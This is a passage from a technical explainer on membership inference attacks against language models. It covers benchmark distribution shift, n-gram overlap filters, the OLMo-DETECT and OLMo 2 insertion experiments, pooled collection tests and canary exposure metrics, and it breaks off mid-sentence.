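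Newer attacks have done no better on held-out text. Meeus and colleagues tested eleven attacks, including five recent ones reported to improve on older methods, on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. On six kinds of text from the Pile, every AUC fell between 0.46 and 0.54. The reported improvements were measured on test sets with a distribution shift, so they may only show that the newer formulas respond more strongly to the shift. The same problem affects studies that used those test sets for other purposes, which Meeus and colleagues say include work on watermarking and unlearning.

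### When a held-out text is partly in the training data

A random split removes the shift, but a held-out text may still share much of its wording with the training data, because people quote each other, reuse legal clauses and copy code. The Pile's creators removed test documents that also appeared in the training set, but this doesn't remove documents that share only some passages with it.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* measures this with runs of seven consecutive words:

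overlap = (runs in the text that also occur in the training data) / (all runs in the text).

A 200-word excerpt contains 194 runs of seven consecutive words. If 63 of them also occur in the training data, the overlap is about 32.5%, the paper's average for held-out Wikipedia articles. The average is 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central, 62.3% for legal texts and 76.9% for code from GitHub. It is only 13.9% for Wikipedia articles from 2023 and later, so using newer articles also lowers the overlap.

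An attack may flag a piece of code as a member when the code is labelled a non-member but the model has seen three quarters of its seven-word sequences. The test counts this as a false positive, even though the attack may have correctly detected that the model had seen most of the wording. With enough cases like this, a low AUC could mean either that the model leaks little or that the labels don't separate what it has seen from what it hasn't.

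The last column of the table above shows the results after discarding non-members with an overlap of more than 20%. The effect is larger for PubMed Central, where the loss attack's score rises from 0.506 to 0.780. But texts that share so little wording with a huge collection from the same source are unusual. The paper warns that this filter departs from the standard membership game, and it doesn't recommend the filter for benchmarks.

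Meeus and colleagues checked the filtered sets with their bag-of-words classifier, which doesn't query any language model. After filtering, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.783 on PubMed Central texts, from 0.502 to 0.730 on arXiv papers, and from 0.507 to 0.860 on GitHub code. The PubMed Central score was about the same as the loss attack's. The filter had removed the overlap but created a new distribution shift.

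A milder filter, which discards only non-members that share more than 80% of their 13-word runs with the training data, left the blind classifier near chance on every source except GitHub, where it scored 0.68. Code overlaps so much with other code that the few files that pass even this filter are unusual. This probably explains why GitHub was the exception in the Pythia experiment, which used the mild filter for GitHub. Plain loss reached an AUC of 0.678 on GitHub code for the largest model, again about the same as the blind classifier.

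The boundary between members and non-members is also unclear for near-copies of training text. An attacker who wants to know about a planned product launch doesn't care whether the training data contained "Product launch in Q2, 2025" or "Q2 2025 release", but the standard game counts only the exact text as a member. To see how attacks treat near-copies, the Pythia researchers replaced a single token in members with a random one. They set the threshold so that the attacks wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. At that threshold, the reference-model attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered members and plain loss flagged none, so both attacks flagged members with one changed token less often than text the model had never seen.

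A random token is a harsh test because any model would assign it a low probability. In a more realistic test, which replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the reference-model attack flagged 4.0% of the altered arXiv texts and 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts, still below the 10% for ordinary non-members. A tester who relied on these attacks would miss leaked information that had been reworded.

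Whether overlap belongs in a test depends on what the test is for. Keeping overlap low makes sense for studying what a model memorizes. But suppose a publisher wants to know whether a developer trained on a whole novel. The model will know the novel's famous lines either way, because they are all over the web. Meeus and colleagues point out that an attack must handle such quotations to be useful in that case, so removing them would make the test easier than the real task.

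### Random splits, cutoffs and checkpoints

The cleanest fix is for the developer to hold out a random part of the data before training. On texts that Meeus and colleagues drew at random from the Pile's training and test sets, their classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 that a fair split should give. Holding out data takes the developer almost no effort, but only a few open models come with such a split, and the Pile is too small to train a state-of-the-art model. Das and colleagues recommend DataComp-LM, a more recent project that drew random pools of web text from a larger collection and trained models of up to about seven billion parameters on them. Most of those models trained on a filtered version of their pool, so Das and colleagues add that the tester must apply exactly the same filter to the non-members to keep the split fair.

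Most widely used models have no such split. One workaround is to accept the shift and require an attack to beat the blind baseline. This doesn't work on WikiMIA, where the baseline scores 0.99. An attack can hardly improve on that, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized nothing. Even where the baseline is lower, a more capable classifier might find a shift that the simple one missed.

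Meeus and colleagues propose using regression discontinuity, a method economists apply when a threshold determines who receives something. If families below a certain income get a benefit, those just below and just above the line should be alike in most other respects, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. For a language model, the threshold is the training cutoff. They tested OpenLLaMA, an open model with public training data, using arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their classifier's AUC fell to 0.534, from 0.69 on the earlier set of arXiv papers, and the membership attacks scored close to chance.

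Texts published a month apart can still differ. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the deadline for ICCV, a large computer-vision conference, was 8 March. Clues that point to members were weaker, and a rule built from them found only 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, but the best membership attack on this comparison found only 2.5%. The method also requires a known cutoff and a source that publishes a lot every month. ArXiv receives more than 10,000 papers a month, but too few crime novels, for example, are published. The result applies only to texts from around the cutoff.

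A training run can also supply the split between members and non-members. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a checkpoint from partway through has not been trained on the later data. If the developer shuffled the data beforehand, the texts before and after that point come from the same mixture, as if they had been split at random. OLMoMIA (2026), a test set for the open model OLMo-7B, takes its members from the first 100,000 training steps and its non-members from steps 400,000 to 500,000. It also groups the texts by meaning, to allow comparisons between groups that are very similar or very different.

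Shi, Xiang and colleagues, who compared 15 attacks, argue that similarity of meaning is the wrong thing to control, because two reports of the same event can use different words and most attacks respond to exact wording. In the Pythia experiments, members that the model had seen in its most recent steps were noticeably easier to detect, so the result depends on how long before the checkpoint the members appeared. Detection also rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and then declined over the rest of the run, so an early checkpoint may leak more than the finished model. The checkpoint method works only where the developer has released both the checkpoints and the order of the data, which rules out the commercial models.

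### Matching the sets on quality, date and vocabulary

OLMo-DETECT, Shi, Xiang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, is the most thorough attempt so far to match the two sets after the fact. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have released all the training data, so membership labels don't depend on guesses about dates. It covers nine sources, from web pages and code to the question sets used late in training.

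For each source, Shi, Xiang and colleagues first looked for non-members in material of the same origin that the developers hadn't used. Where the developers had kept only texts above some quality score, the unused texts all scored lower. The researchers therefore took non-members from just below the threshold and members from just above it, much as Meeus and colleagues did with dates. For the web pages, the average score was 0.01809 for non-members and 0.01811 for members. They then discarded every non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-word runs with the training data, which left an average overlap of 5.3%. No candidates from two sources, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, passed this filter, so they dropped both sources.

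Finally, they searched the training data for a set of members to match these non-members. The search swapped texts in and out until the two sets agreed as closely as possible in word frequencies and, where dates were available, in the mean and spread of the dates. The sets also contain the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. As a check, they ran a bag-of-words classifier on each source. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and was always within 0.02 of that.

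Under these conditions, the 15 attacks had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best of them, the zlib ratio, reached 0.68. Results varied widely with the kind of text. The attacks that the paper counts as working, those with an overall AUC of at least 0.60, averaged 0.86 on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. They averaged 0.50 on academic papers. On one of the mathematics sets, GSM8K, the zlib ratio separated members from non-members almost perfectly for the largest model, with an AUC of 0.99. An attack that learned from labelled examples also reached 0.68, but only when it had trained on texts from the source under test, and it averaged 0.61 on a source it hadn't trained on.

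Shi, Xiang and colleagues then reintroduced a distribution shift. For seven of the sources, they kept the non-members and drew new members at random, matching only the number of texts and tokens. Every attack in this comparison changed significantly on at least three sources, and the largest change was 0.42. The changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of plain loss rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib score fell by 0.31. A shift can hide leakage as well as exaggerate it, so a low score on badly matched sets doesn't show that a model is safe.

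Trust in the matched version depends partly on the blind baseline. Its AUC of 0.50 shows that this classifier found no difference, which is expected because it uses only word frequencies and the search chose members whose word frequencies would match. The check confirms that the search worked, but it can't reveal differences in word order, phrasing or formatting. Some sources also contribute only 113 to 156 texts on each side, which gives a classifier little to learn from.

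The AUC is an average, so it can also be close to 0.5 when a few members are easy to identify. Suppose that 3% of the members contain some character that never appears in a non-member, and that the sets are otherwise identical. The AUC is then 0.03 + 0.97/2 = 0.515, well within the range reported for OLMo-DETECT, but a blind rule could pick out those 3% with no false positives. LAION-MI, the set of image captions in the table of blind baselines, had a similar problem. Its creators translated foreign captions into English to serve as non-members, then selected texts that a classifier could not easily tell apart on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, that appeared in some of the members. Das and colleagues used clues like these to identify 8.9% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Searching OLMo-DETECT for such clues and reporting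 the blind TPR at a low FPR would be a stricter check than the bag-of-words AUC.

The overlap filter is a bigger worry, because the earlier filter on the Pile introduced a shift of its own. Every member is part of the training data, so it overlaps with that data completely. Treating members and non-members alike would mean comparing each member with the *rest* of the training data and discarding it if 20% or more of its 13-word runs also occur there. The paper's main text lists quality, date, vocabulary and length as the criteria for choosing members, but not overlap with other documents.

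One of the paper's figures suggests that members from web pages, at least, were not filtered this way. Each occurs nine times in the training data, but the models made at most one and a half passes over it, so most of those occurrences must be separate copies. An equivalent filter would have removed these members. The test on web pages therefore compares texts that other sites had copied with texts that share almost no wording with anything in the collection. Members from the web pages about mathematics and from the code occur once each. That rules out additional complete copies but not shared passages, so it remains unclear whether those members were filtered.

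In the Pythia experiment, removing the non-members with the most overlap raised the AUC of every attack on every kind of text that the paper reports. If the filter has the same effect here, 0.68 is too high. The effect may well be smaller here, because matching the vocabulary should remove part of it, and the results with the shift put back suggest that its direction is hard to predict. OLMo 2's training data is public, so anyone could check by filtering the members in the same way and running the attacks again.

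## What membership inference finds in controlled tests

On fair test sets, attacks that need little compute mostly score between 0.5 and 0.6. The model may retain very little about any one text, or it may retain a good deal that the attacks miss. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows how the model would have scored a text if it hadn't trained on it. Researchers can find out only by training models with and without chosen texts. Hayes and colleagues did this with thousands of small models, and a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm did it within the official training recipe of an open model.

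### A strong attack on small models

Hayes and colleagues trained models with 10 million to one billion parameters on samples of C4, a public collection of web text, and attacked them with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection, so the attack could not exploit differences in date or source.

The most realistic setting was a single pass over the amount of text that a well-known scaling rule recommends for the model's size, about seven million texts for a model with 140 million parameters. In this setting, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 even with many reference models. The attack beat chance, so the models retained something about individual texts, but it couldn't separate most members from non-members.

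AUC also didn't rise steadily with model size. Under the scaling rule, larger models train on more text, and the two changes seem to have opposite effects on AUC. When models of every size trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR rose with each increase in size. Commercial models have far more parameters and training text than any model in this experiment, so these results can't be used to predict their AUC.

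Less training text didn't always make members easier to find. Among 140-million-parameter models trained for one pass over their data, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about one million training texts. It was below 0.7 for the smallest training sets (about 50,000 texts) and the largest (about ten million).

Repeated passes over the data had a clearer effect. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Hayes and colleagues report a higher starting value, 0.678, for another model of the same size after one pass. They attribute the gap to a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and to variation between runs. If such details can change the AUC by 0.1, a difference of a few hundredths between two papers may not reflect any difference between the attacks they compare.

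AUC rose during the training of a single model, but at low FPRs the attack sometimes found fewer members after a later pass than after an earlier one. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an attack's average accuracy doesn't indicate how it performs at low FPRs.

### Verdicts that change with the random seed

Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million parameters on the same set of about 500,000 texts. They changed only the random seed, a number that determined the order in which each copy saw the texts. They attacked every copy with the same reference models and set each threshold to give the same FPR.

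The attack's AUC hardly changed from copy to copy, averaging 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but its verdicts on single texts changed a lot. At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning the attack flagged each of these texts in roughly 41% to 59% of the copies. For 39.8% of members, the verdicts from two randomly chosen copies would differ at least 40% of the time, compared with 0.2% of non-members.

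The problem remains at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were for members whose verdicts resembled coin flips.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that for such texts the attack doesn't produce reliable knowledge about membership, even when its verdict is right. This slightly overstates the problem for positive verdicts. The attack flags non-members only 2% of the time on average, so a flag is still evidence of membership, even for a text that it would flag in half of all runs. The instability weakens negative verdicts more. If the attack clears a text that it would have flagged in the next training run, the text's owner learns almost nothing.

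Part of the instability probably comes from the order of the training texts. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training were easier to detect, and a new seed changes which texts come late. Longer texts also tended to be easier to detect.

### A coin flip inside an official training run

LiRA's score measures how well one attack works, but it doesn't directly measure how much a single text changed the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured that change in OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. AI2 has released the data, the training recipe and copies of the model from before and after mid-training. A seed fixes the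 order of the data, so anyone can reconstruct that order.

The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers collected documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They paired documents of similar length from the same source that the model, before mid-training, found about equally hard to predict.
2. For each of 7,814 pairs, a coin flip decided which document to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
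3. They re-ran mid-training with AI2's data in AI2's order, except that the chosen documents took the place of about 0.2% of the chunks of text.
4. They compared the resulting model with the one AI2 had released, which had gone through the same stage without the inserted documents.

The fourth step saves a great deal of computation because AI2 had already trained the comparison model. The coin flip makes membership random, as the membership game requires, and the pairing removes most of the difference in difficulty between members and non-members.

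The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and that the researchers inserted only once. They checked the candidates against all of the model's training data and replaced the 156 that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it. Shorter or reworded overlaps may remain.

For each document they computed a gain:

gain = loss under AI2's model − loss under the new model.

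The effect of training on a document is the document's gain minus the gain of its held-out partner. This difference averaged 0.0221, so one exposure made each token of a document about 2.2% more probable. In the invented example of the spare key, training lowered the loss by 1.50, nearly 70 times as much. The effect was small but consistent, as the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

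### Why the trace rarely identifies a document

A tester with only the finished model would detect almost none of this effect. On these documents, plain loss reached an AUC of 0.519, the zlib ratio 0.517, Min-K% 0.527 and Min-K%++ 0.559. The best method that needed no reference model reached 0.566. It is similar to Min-K%++ but averages over all tokens and does not divide by the standard deviation. None of these attacks found more than 1.6% of members at an FPR of 1%.

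Subtracting a reference model's loss changes the picture, and the result depends on how closely the reference resembles the target.

| Reference model | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best score) | 0.566 | |
| OLMo 2 1B before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A separate AI2 run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| AI2's released model, with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

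The target model and the documents are the same in every row, so the low AUC in the first row is a weakness of the attacks. Most of the evidence was available, but the tester needed a good comparison to detect it. The third row shows that the order of the data matters little on average, so an outsider who could train a model on the same data would do nearly as well as someone with the exact counterpart. Getting that data is the harder part, and AI2's separate run used the same data.

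Yet even the best reference rarely identifies a document. At an FPR of 1%, the attack found 3.8% of the members, and at 0.1% it found 0.19%. The average effect was 0.0221, but it varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Training shifted the scores of the whole group upwards by less than their normal spread, so few members ended up above the highest non-members. (The AUC is lower than the 85.4% of correctly ordered pairs because it compares a random member with a random non-member, which may come from another source.)

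Suppose that one candidate document in a hundred is a member and that a tester checks 10,000. Of the 100 members, the attack flags about 4. Of the 9,900 non-members, it flags 99. Only about 4% of the flagged documents are members, and the tester has missed 96 of the 100. In general,

share of flagged texts that are members = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR),

where *p* is the share of members among the candidates. With a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, whatever they were before.

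| Members among the candidates | Members among the flagged documents |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

The respectable result in the bottom row assumes that half of the candidates are members. That assumption might suit a publisher with good reason to suspect a developer, but it hardly suits someone searching a large archive. Banaei and colleagues also tried a standard procedure that picks out individual members while aiming to keep wrong picks to 5% of the total. With this attack, it picked out no members, even when half of the candidates were members.

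Dividing each score by an estimate of its random error raised the TPR from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source, so that StackExchange posts no longer had to score higher than arXiv papers to be flagged, raised it to 31.4%. The improvement varied by source. With separate thresholds but without the division, the attack found 52.0% of the StackExchange posts and 5.5% of the full arXiv papers, although training had lowered the loss by a similar amount on both. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores vary less, so the same small shift is easier to detect. Even for these posts, if one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about a third of the flagged ones would be members.

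Before the experiment, the researchers had planned only the basic comparison with a reference model, and they added these refinements later. The separate thresholds were also set using very few high-scoring non-members, so the 31.4% and the 52.0% are much less certain than the 3.8%.

### Gains in documents the model never saw

Held-out arXiv papers also gained 0.0421 on average, more than the 0.0232 that an arXiv paper gained from being in the training data. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. The new model had trained on thousands of extra arXiv papers, which made up 90% of the inserted text, and had apparently become better at predicting arXiv papers in general.

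A tester who only checks whether a document is more predictable to the target than to the reference would count this improvement as evidence of membership. The effect of training on similar papers would then outweigh the effect of training on the paper itself. The experiment needed pairs because subtracting the partner's gain removes, on average, the effect of similar papers.

The gains also varied from document to document, which accounts for much of the difficulty with single documents. Their standard deviation among held-out documents was 0.0286, while two official runs that differed only in data order gave results just 0.0075 apart on unseen documents. Most of the noise that makes a member hard to detect therefore seems to come from the other documents the researchers inserted at the same time.

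This limits what we can conclude from the 3.8%. AI2's model differs from the new model by all 7,814 inserted documents, although Banaei and colleagues call it the exact counterfactual. The ideal reference for judging one document would also have trained on the other 7,813. An attacker with such a model would face less noise and might identify many more members. The experiment doesn't show how many, and no ordinary attacker would have that model.

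### Why a collection is easier to detect than a document

A rights holder often wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a whole archive. Averaging the same weak scores over the archive's documents can show this, because much of the variation between documents cancels out.

For one pair, the effect is 0.0221 and the standard deviation is 0.0309, a ratio of 0.71. Averaging over *m* pairs leaves the effect unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √*m*. With 13 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0309/3.61 = 0.0086, and the ratio rises to 2.6. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate requires an average about 1.6 times its standard deviation, which 13 pairs exceed about four times in five. When Banaei and colleagues drew sets of 13 pairs from their results, 81% of the sets passed this test. Without pairing, ranking groups of documents by average score gave an AUC of 0.949 for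 groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty.

The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. When the reference is the model from before mid-training, that ratio is only 0.27, about 2.6 times weaker, so the tester needs nearly seven times as many pairs, which gives the 87 in the table.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for an accusation, because about five of every 100 archives that the developer had never used would look like training data. By the same calculation, lowering the rate to 0.1% while still detecting four in five collections would take about 30 pairs with the best reference, which is still a small number for a newspaper or publisher.

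Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had already argued that membership inference works on language models if the tester has enough text. They used two Pythia models and the random split of the Pile, and they needed no reference model. They cut documents into passages short enough for the model to read at once, computed ten simple scores for each passage, including zlib and Min-K% scores, and trained a classifier on known members and non-members to combine them. They then compared the passages from a document or collection with passages from known non-members. These are the AUCs for the larger model, with 6.9 billion parameters:

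| Unit tested | arXiv | Wikipedia | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Passage | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.513 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.844 | 0.709 |

Pooling enough text raises an AUC of 0.528, which most people would read as a failed attack, to 0.943. Pooling can't create a signal where there is none. For GitHub code, the AUC was 0.494 for passages and 0.497 for collections. Puerto and colleagues estimate that pooling is worthwhile only when passages have an AUC above 0.51, and that collections reach between 0.6 and 0.9 when passages score 0.53.

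The figures for collections are less certain than they look in the table. The Pile contains only about 4,800 held-out arXiv documents, enough for nine non-overlapping collections of 500. The researchers therefore drew 1,000 overlapping collections, so any chance peculiarity in those documents affects all the collections. On Hacker News, the AUC was 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.34 across five repetitions, so the method could easily be no better than guessing.

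Pooling cancels only the errors that vary from document to document. If the suspected documents differ systematically from the known non-members, that difference stays in the average while the noise shrinks, so a larger collection makes the wrong answer look more certain. Banaei and colleagues showed this with arXiv papers that they had never inserted. When they compared sets of 13 such papers with StackExchange posts, the test classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials.

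A pooled test therefore needs better-matched sets than a test of single texts. On random samples from the Pile, the blind classifier of Meeus and colleagues scored close enough to 0.5 that the samples could be used to judge attacks on single texts. But if a real difference between two sets let a blind classifier score 0.53 on single passages, pooling could produce a very convincing score even if the model had memorized nothing. Running a blind baseline on whole collections would detect at least the more obvious mismatches.

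The tester also needs suitable non-members, which are hard to find for a publisher whose entire archive is online. Puerto and colleagues suggest using texts that the owner filtered out while preparing a collection. These are probably worse or odder than the texts the owner kept, so they could introduce the kind of difference between members and non-members that the test has to avoid. Unpublished drafts would have the same problem.

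The documents in a collection should also be either all members or all non-members, because a mixture weakens the average signal. In a test on collections of 20 questions, the method of Puerto and colleagues still recognized a collection when 20% of its questions were non-members, but when half were, it classified the collection as a member only half of the time. A positive result on a collection also doesn't establish whether any particular document in it, such as one patient's record, was in the training data.

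### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Most of these results concern texts that appeared once in a model's training data. Popular texts appear many times on the web, so Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times. The average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Copies | Average effect on the loss | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
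| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The attack begins to find most of the members somewhere between four and eight copies. The 79% figure for eight copies is rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy and the single highest-scoring non-member therefore sets the threshold. Even if the figure is accurate, wrong flags would outnumber correct ones by 99 to 79 in every 10,000 candidates if one candidate in a hundred were a member.

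Repeat exposure to text from the model's earlier training data was also easy to detect. Wikipedia pages from that data reached an AUC of 0.957 after one more exposure, compared with 0.767 for the previously unseen documents. The test compared these pages with others that were also in the earlier data but were not repeated, so it detected the extra exposure rather than membership itself.

Further training, by contrast, makes a document harder to detect. The researchers scored every document on 24 checkpoints from mid-training to track this. Documents from the first 4,000 updates had an average effect of 0.084 when first measured and kept 21% of it to the end of the stage. Documents from after update 20,000 started at 0.022 and kept 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so early and late documents were about equally detectable by then. The early documents had a larger effect at first because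 the learning rate was still high, but that effect had more time to fade.

The balance is specific to this schedule, which may also explain why Hayes and colleagues found that late texts were easier to detect while Banaei and colleagues found almost no difference. The true losses are probably larger than these percentages, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after the insertion, when some of the effect had already gone. The experiment covers only the last 50 billion tokens of training, so it did not measure the effect of a text that the model saw once near the start of the preceding 4 trillion tokens, which may well be much smaller.

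Before release, developers usually put a model through post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. OLMo 2's post-training uses example answers, then people's or models' preferences between answers, and finally problems whose answers a program can check. Banaei and colleagues put both models through all three stages. Afterwards, the average effect of having trained on a document was 89% as large as before. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% stayed low, at 4.7%.

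So post-training is a poor way to remove traces of the training data, but it often changes which documents stand out. The effects on individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32. The AUC for StackExchange posts, which were very easy to detect after mid-training, fell from 0.962 to 0.745. The tester in this comparison also had a reference model that had gone through identical post-training, which someone investigating a commercial chatbot would not have.

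Membership inference works better when a model has been trained further on the small collection that the tester wants to detect. Puerto and colleagues trained a Pythia model for four passes over a set of Wikipedia articles, after which their test reached an AUC of 0.997 on collections of 500. On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model fine-tuned to answer questions, the test reached 0.793 even on single questions.

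### What a near-chance score permits one to say

An AUC of 0.52 means that plain loss can't pick out members from those texts. The model may still have retained something, since plain loss gave almost the same AUC on OLMo 2 for documents that had left traces a reference model could reveal. A developer who cites a low score as evidence that a model leaks little needs to show that the attack would have detected leakage, for example by running it on texts that the developer deliberately repeated in the training data.

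A low score from an attack with a close reference model is better evidence. It supports the claim that an outsider with less information would struggle to tell whether a typical text, seen once, was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve. That seems reasonable for the simple scores in use today, but the results don't put an upper bound on leakage. Banaei and colleagues raised their AUC from 0.767 to 0.816 just by combining the reference comparison with Min-K%, and they didn't try attacks that use the model's internal activations.

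A test's precision also depends on the number of texts. With 100 members and 100 non-members, chance alone can move an AUC by about 0.08 in either direction, so a measured 0.50 is compatible with a true value of 0.55. With the 4,832 pairs from OLMo 2, the margin is about 0.01. An AUC of 0.53 on passages can be enough to expose a collection, so a small test with a result near 0.5 can't rule out such a leak.

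Banaei and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about single documents should report the TPR at a low FPR and the share of flagged documents that would be members at a stated base rate. They also propose that a paper with only an AUC should describe its result as one about collections. By that standard, most of the near-chance results on large language models are little help in judging whether a publisher could prove that its archive was used. They are good reason to distrust any claim, based only on the model's probabilities, that a particular article was in the training data.

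## Canary exposure: measuring memory of planted secrets

The OLMo 2 experiment needed matched pairs because real documents differ in how predictable they are. Testers can avoid this problem by making up the text themselves. If they draw a nine-digit number at random and add it to the training data, general knowledge of language can't help a model predict it, and every other nine-digit number can serve as a comparison.

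Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, turned this idea into a test. They called the planted text a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of gas. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a template with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by space for nine digits.
2. Draw a secret at random from all the possible ones and put it in the gap.
3. Plant the canary in the training data a set number of times, and train the model in the same way as the version meant for release.
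4. Compute the model's loss on the template with every possible secret in the gap, and rank the secrets from the lowest loss to the highest.

The exposure of the canary, in bits, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zeros, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure |
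|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

Halving the rank adds one bit of exposure, because the scale is based on how much the model reduces the number of guesses needed to find the secret. Someone without the model would need about 500 million guesses, on average, to hit the right number. Working down the model's ranking takes as many guesses as the number's rank, so a rank of 1,000 means 1,000 guesses, a reduction by a factor of 500,000.

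Carlini and colleagues tried this on a small model with about 600,000 parameters, trained on five megabytes of financial news. The planted number, 281265017, ranked first of the billion possible numbers. The second, 281265117, differed by one digit and was about a fifteenth as probable. But a user who typed "The random number is" and always took the most probable next digit would not have got the secret, because the most probable first digit was 0. Exposure measures what someone could learn if they knew the template, could see the probabilities and were willing to search. The researchers' search algorithm, which extends the most probable beginnings first, recovered a planted nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

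### Ranking against a sample

Ranking every possible secret is impractical for longer ones. For 16-digit credit card numbers, Carlini and colleagues estimated that it would take 4,100 years on a single graphics processor. Testers therefore usually draw *n* more canaries from the same template, keep them out of the training data, and rank the planted canary against those. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, gives this version as

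exposure = log₂(*n*) − log₂(rank),

where the rank is 1 if the planted canary has a lower loss than all the unused ones.

This version has a ceiling of log₂(*n*). With 1,000 unused canaries, the exposure can't exceed 10.0, even if the secret would have ranked first among a billion. A result at the ceiling therefore gives only a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random alternatives ranks above the planted canary, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all possible secrets would, which means an exposure of at least 8.4.

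Carlini and colleagues removed the ceiling on estimated exposure by fitting a smooth curve to the losses of the unused canaries and calculating how much of the curve lies below the planted canary's loss. The estimate depends on the low end of the curve, where there are few losses to check it against, but it was reliable in their own tests. When they trained many models with a secret from about a billion possibilities, their search always recovered the secret if the estimated exposure was above 33 and never did if it was below 31.

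Exposures are comparable only between secrets drawn from equally large sets of possibilities. Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and measured the exposure of real secrets in them. They could extract a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure is about 29.9 bits for a nine-digit number and 53.2 for a sixteen-digit one, so the card number still ranked only around 150,000th among the possible numbers.

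If a model has memorized nothing, the median exposure of its planted canaries is still 1, because each canary is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking and half land in the top half. The mean is higher, about 1.44, because the logarithm gives the top-ranked canaries much higher exposures, so Jagielski prefers the median. By chance, a quarter of canaries reach an exposure of 2, and in general a share of 2⁻ᵉ reach an exposure of *e*. If a tester plants 64 canaries in such a model, there is a nearly two-in-three chance that at least one reaches an exposure of 6. A report that quotes only the most exposed canary should therefore compare its exposure with the maximum expected by chance.

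### Exposure as a false-positive rate

Rearranging the formula gives

rank / *n* = 2⁻ᵉ,

where *e* is the exposure. The left side is, apart from a rounding term of 1/*n*, the share of unused canaries that rank at least as high as the planted one. It is also the FPR of an attacker who flags every text with a loss at or below that of the planted canary, so an exposure of *e* corresponds to an FPR of 2⁻ᵉ.

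The TPR depends on the other planted canaries. Jagielski sets the threshold at the median planted canary's loss, which makes the TPR 50%. A median exposure of 10 then means a plain loss attack finds half of the planted canaries at an FPR of about 0.1%. The TPR at an FPR of 1% is the share of planted canaries with an exposure of at least 6.6. Exposure and membership inference therefore summarize the same losses in different ways, and a canary test is a membership test on texts the tester made up.

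The largest test in *The Secret Sharer* was on Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of five or seven random words among a billion word sequences, some once and others up to 10,000 times. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised it only to 10. Because exposure depends on rank, a value of 10 means only that about one random phrase in 1,000 had a loss as low as the canary's. It doesn't show that the model was 1,000 times more likely to generate the canary than another random phrase, although the paper describes it that way.

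### Testing a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits every attack to a TPR of at most *e*^ε × FPR (here *e* is the mathematical constant, and δ is left out). An attack on canaries can therefore show that ε must be at least a certain size. With the threshold at the median canary,

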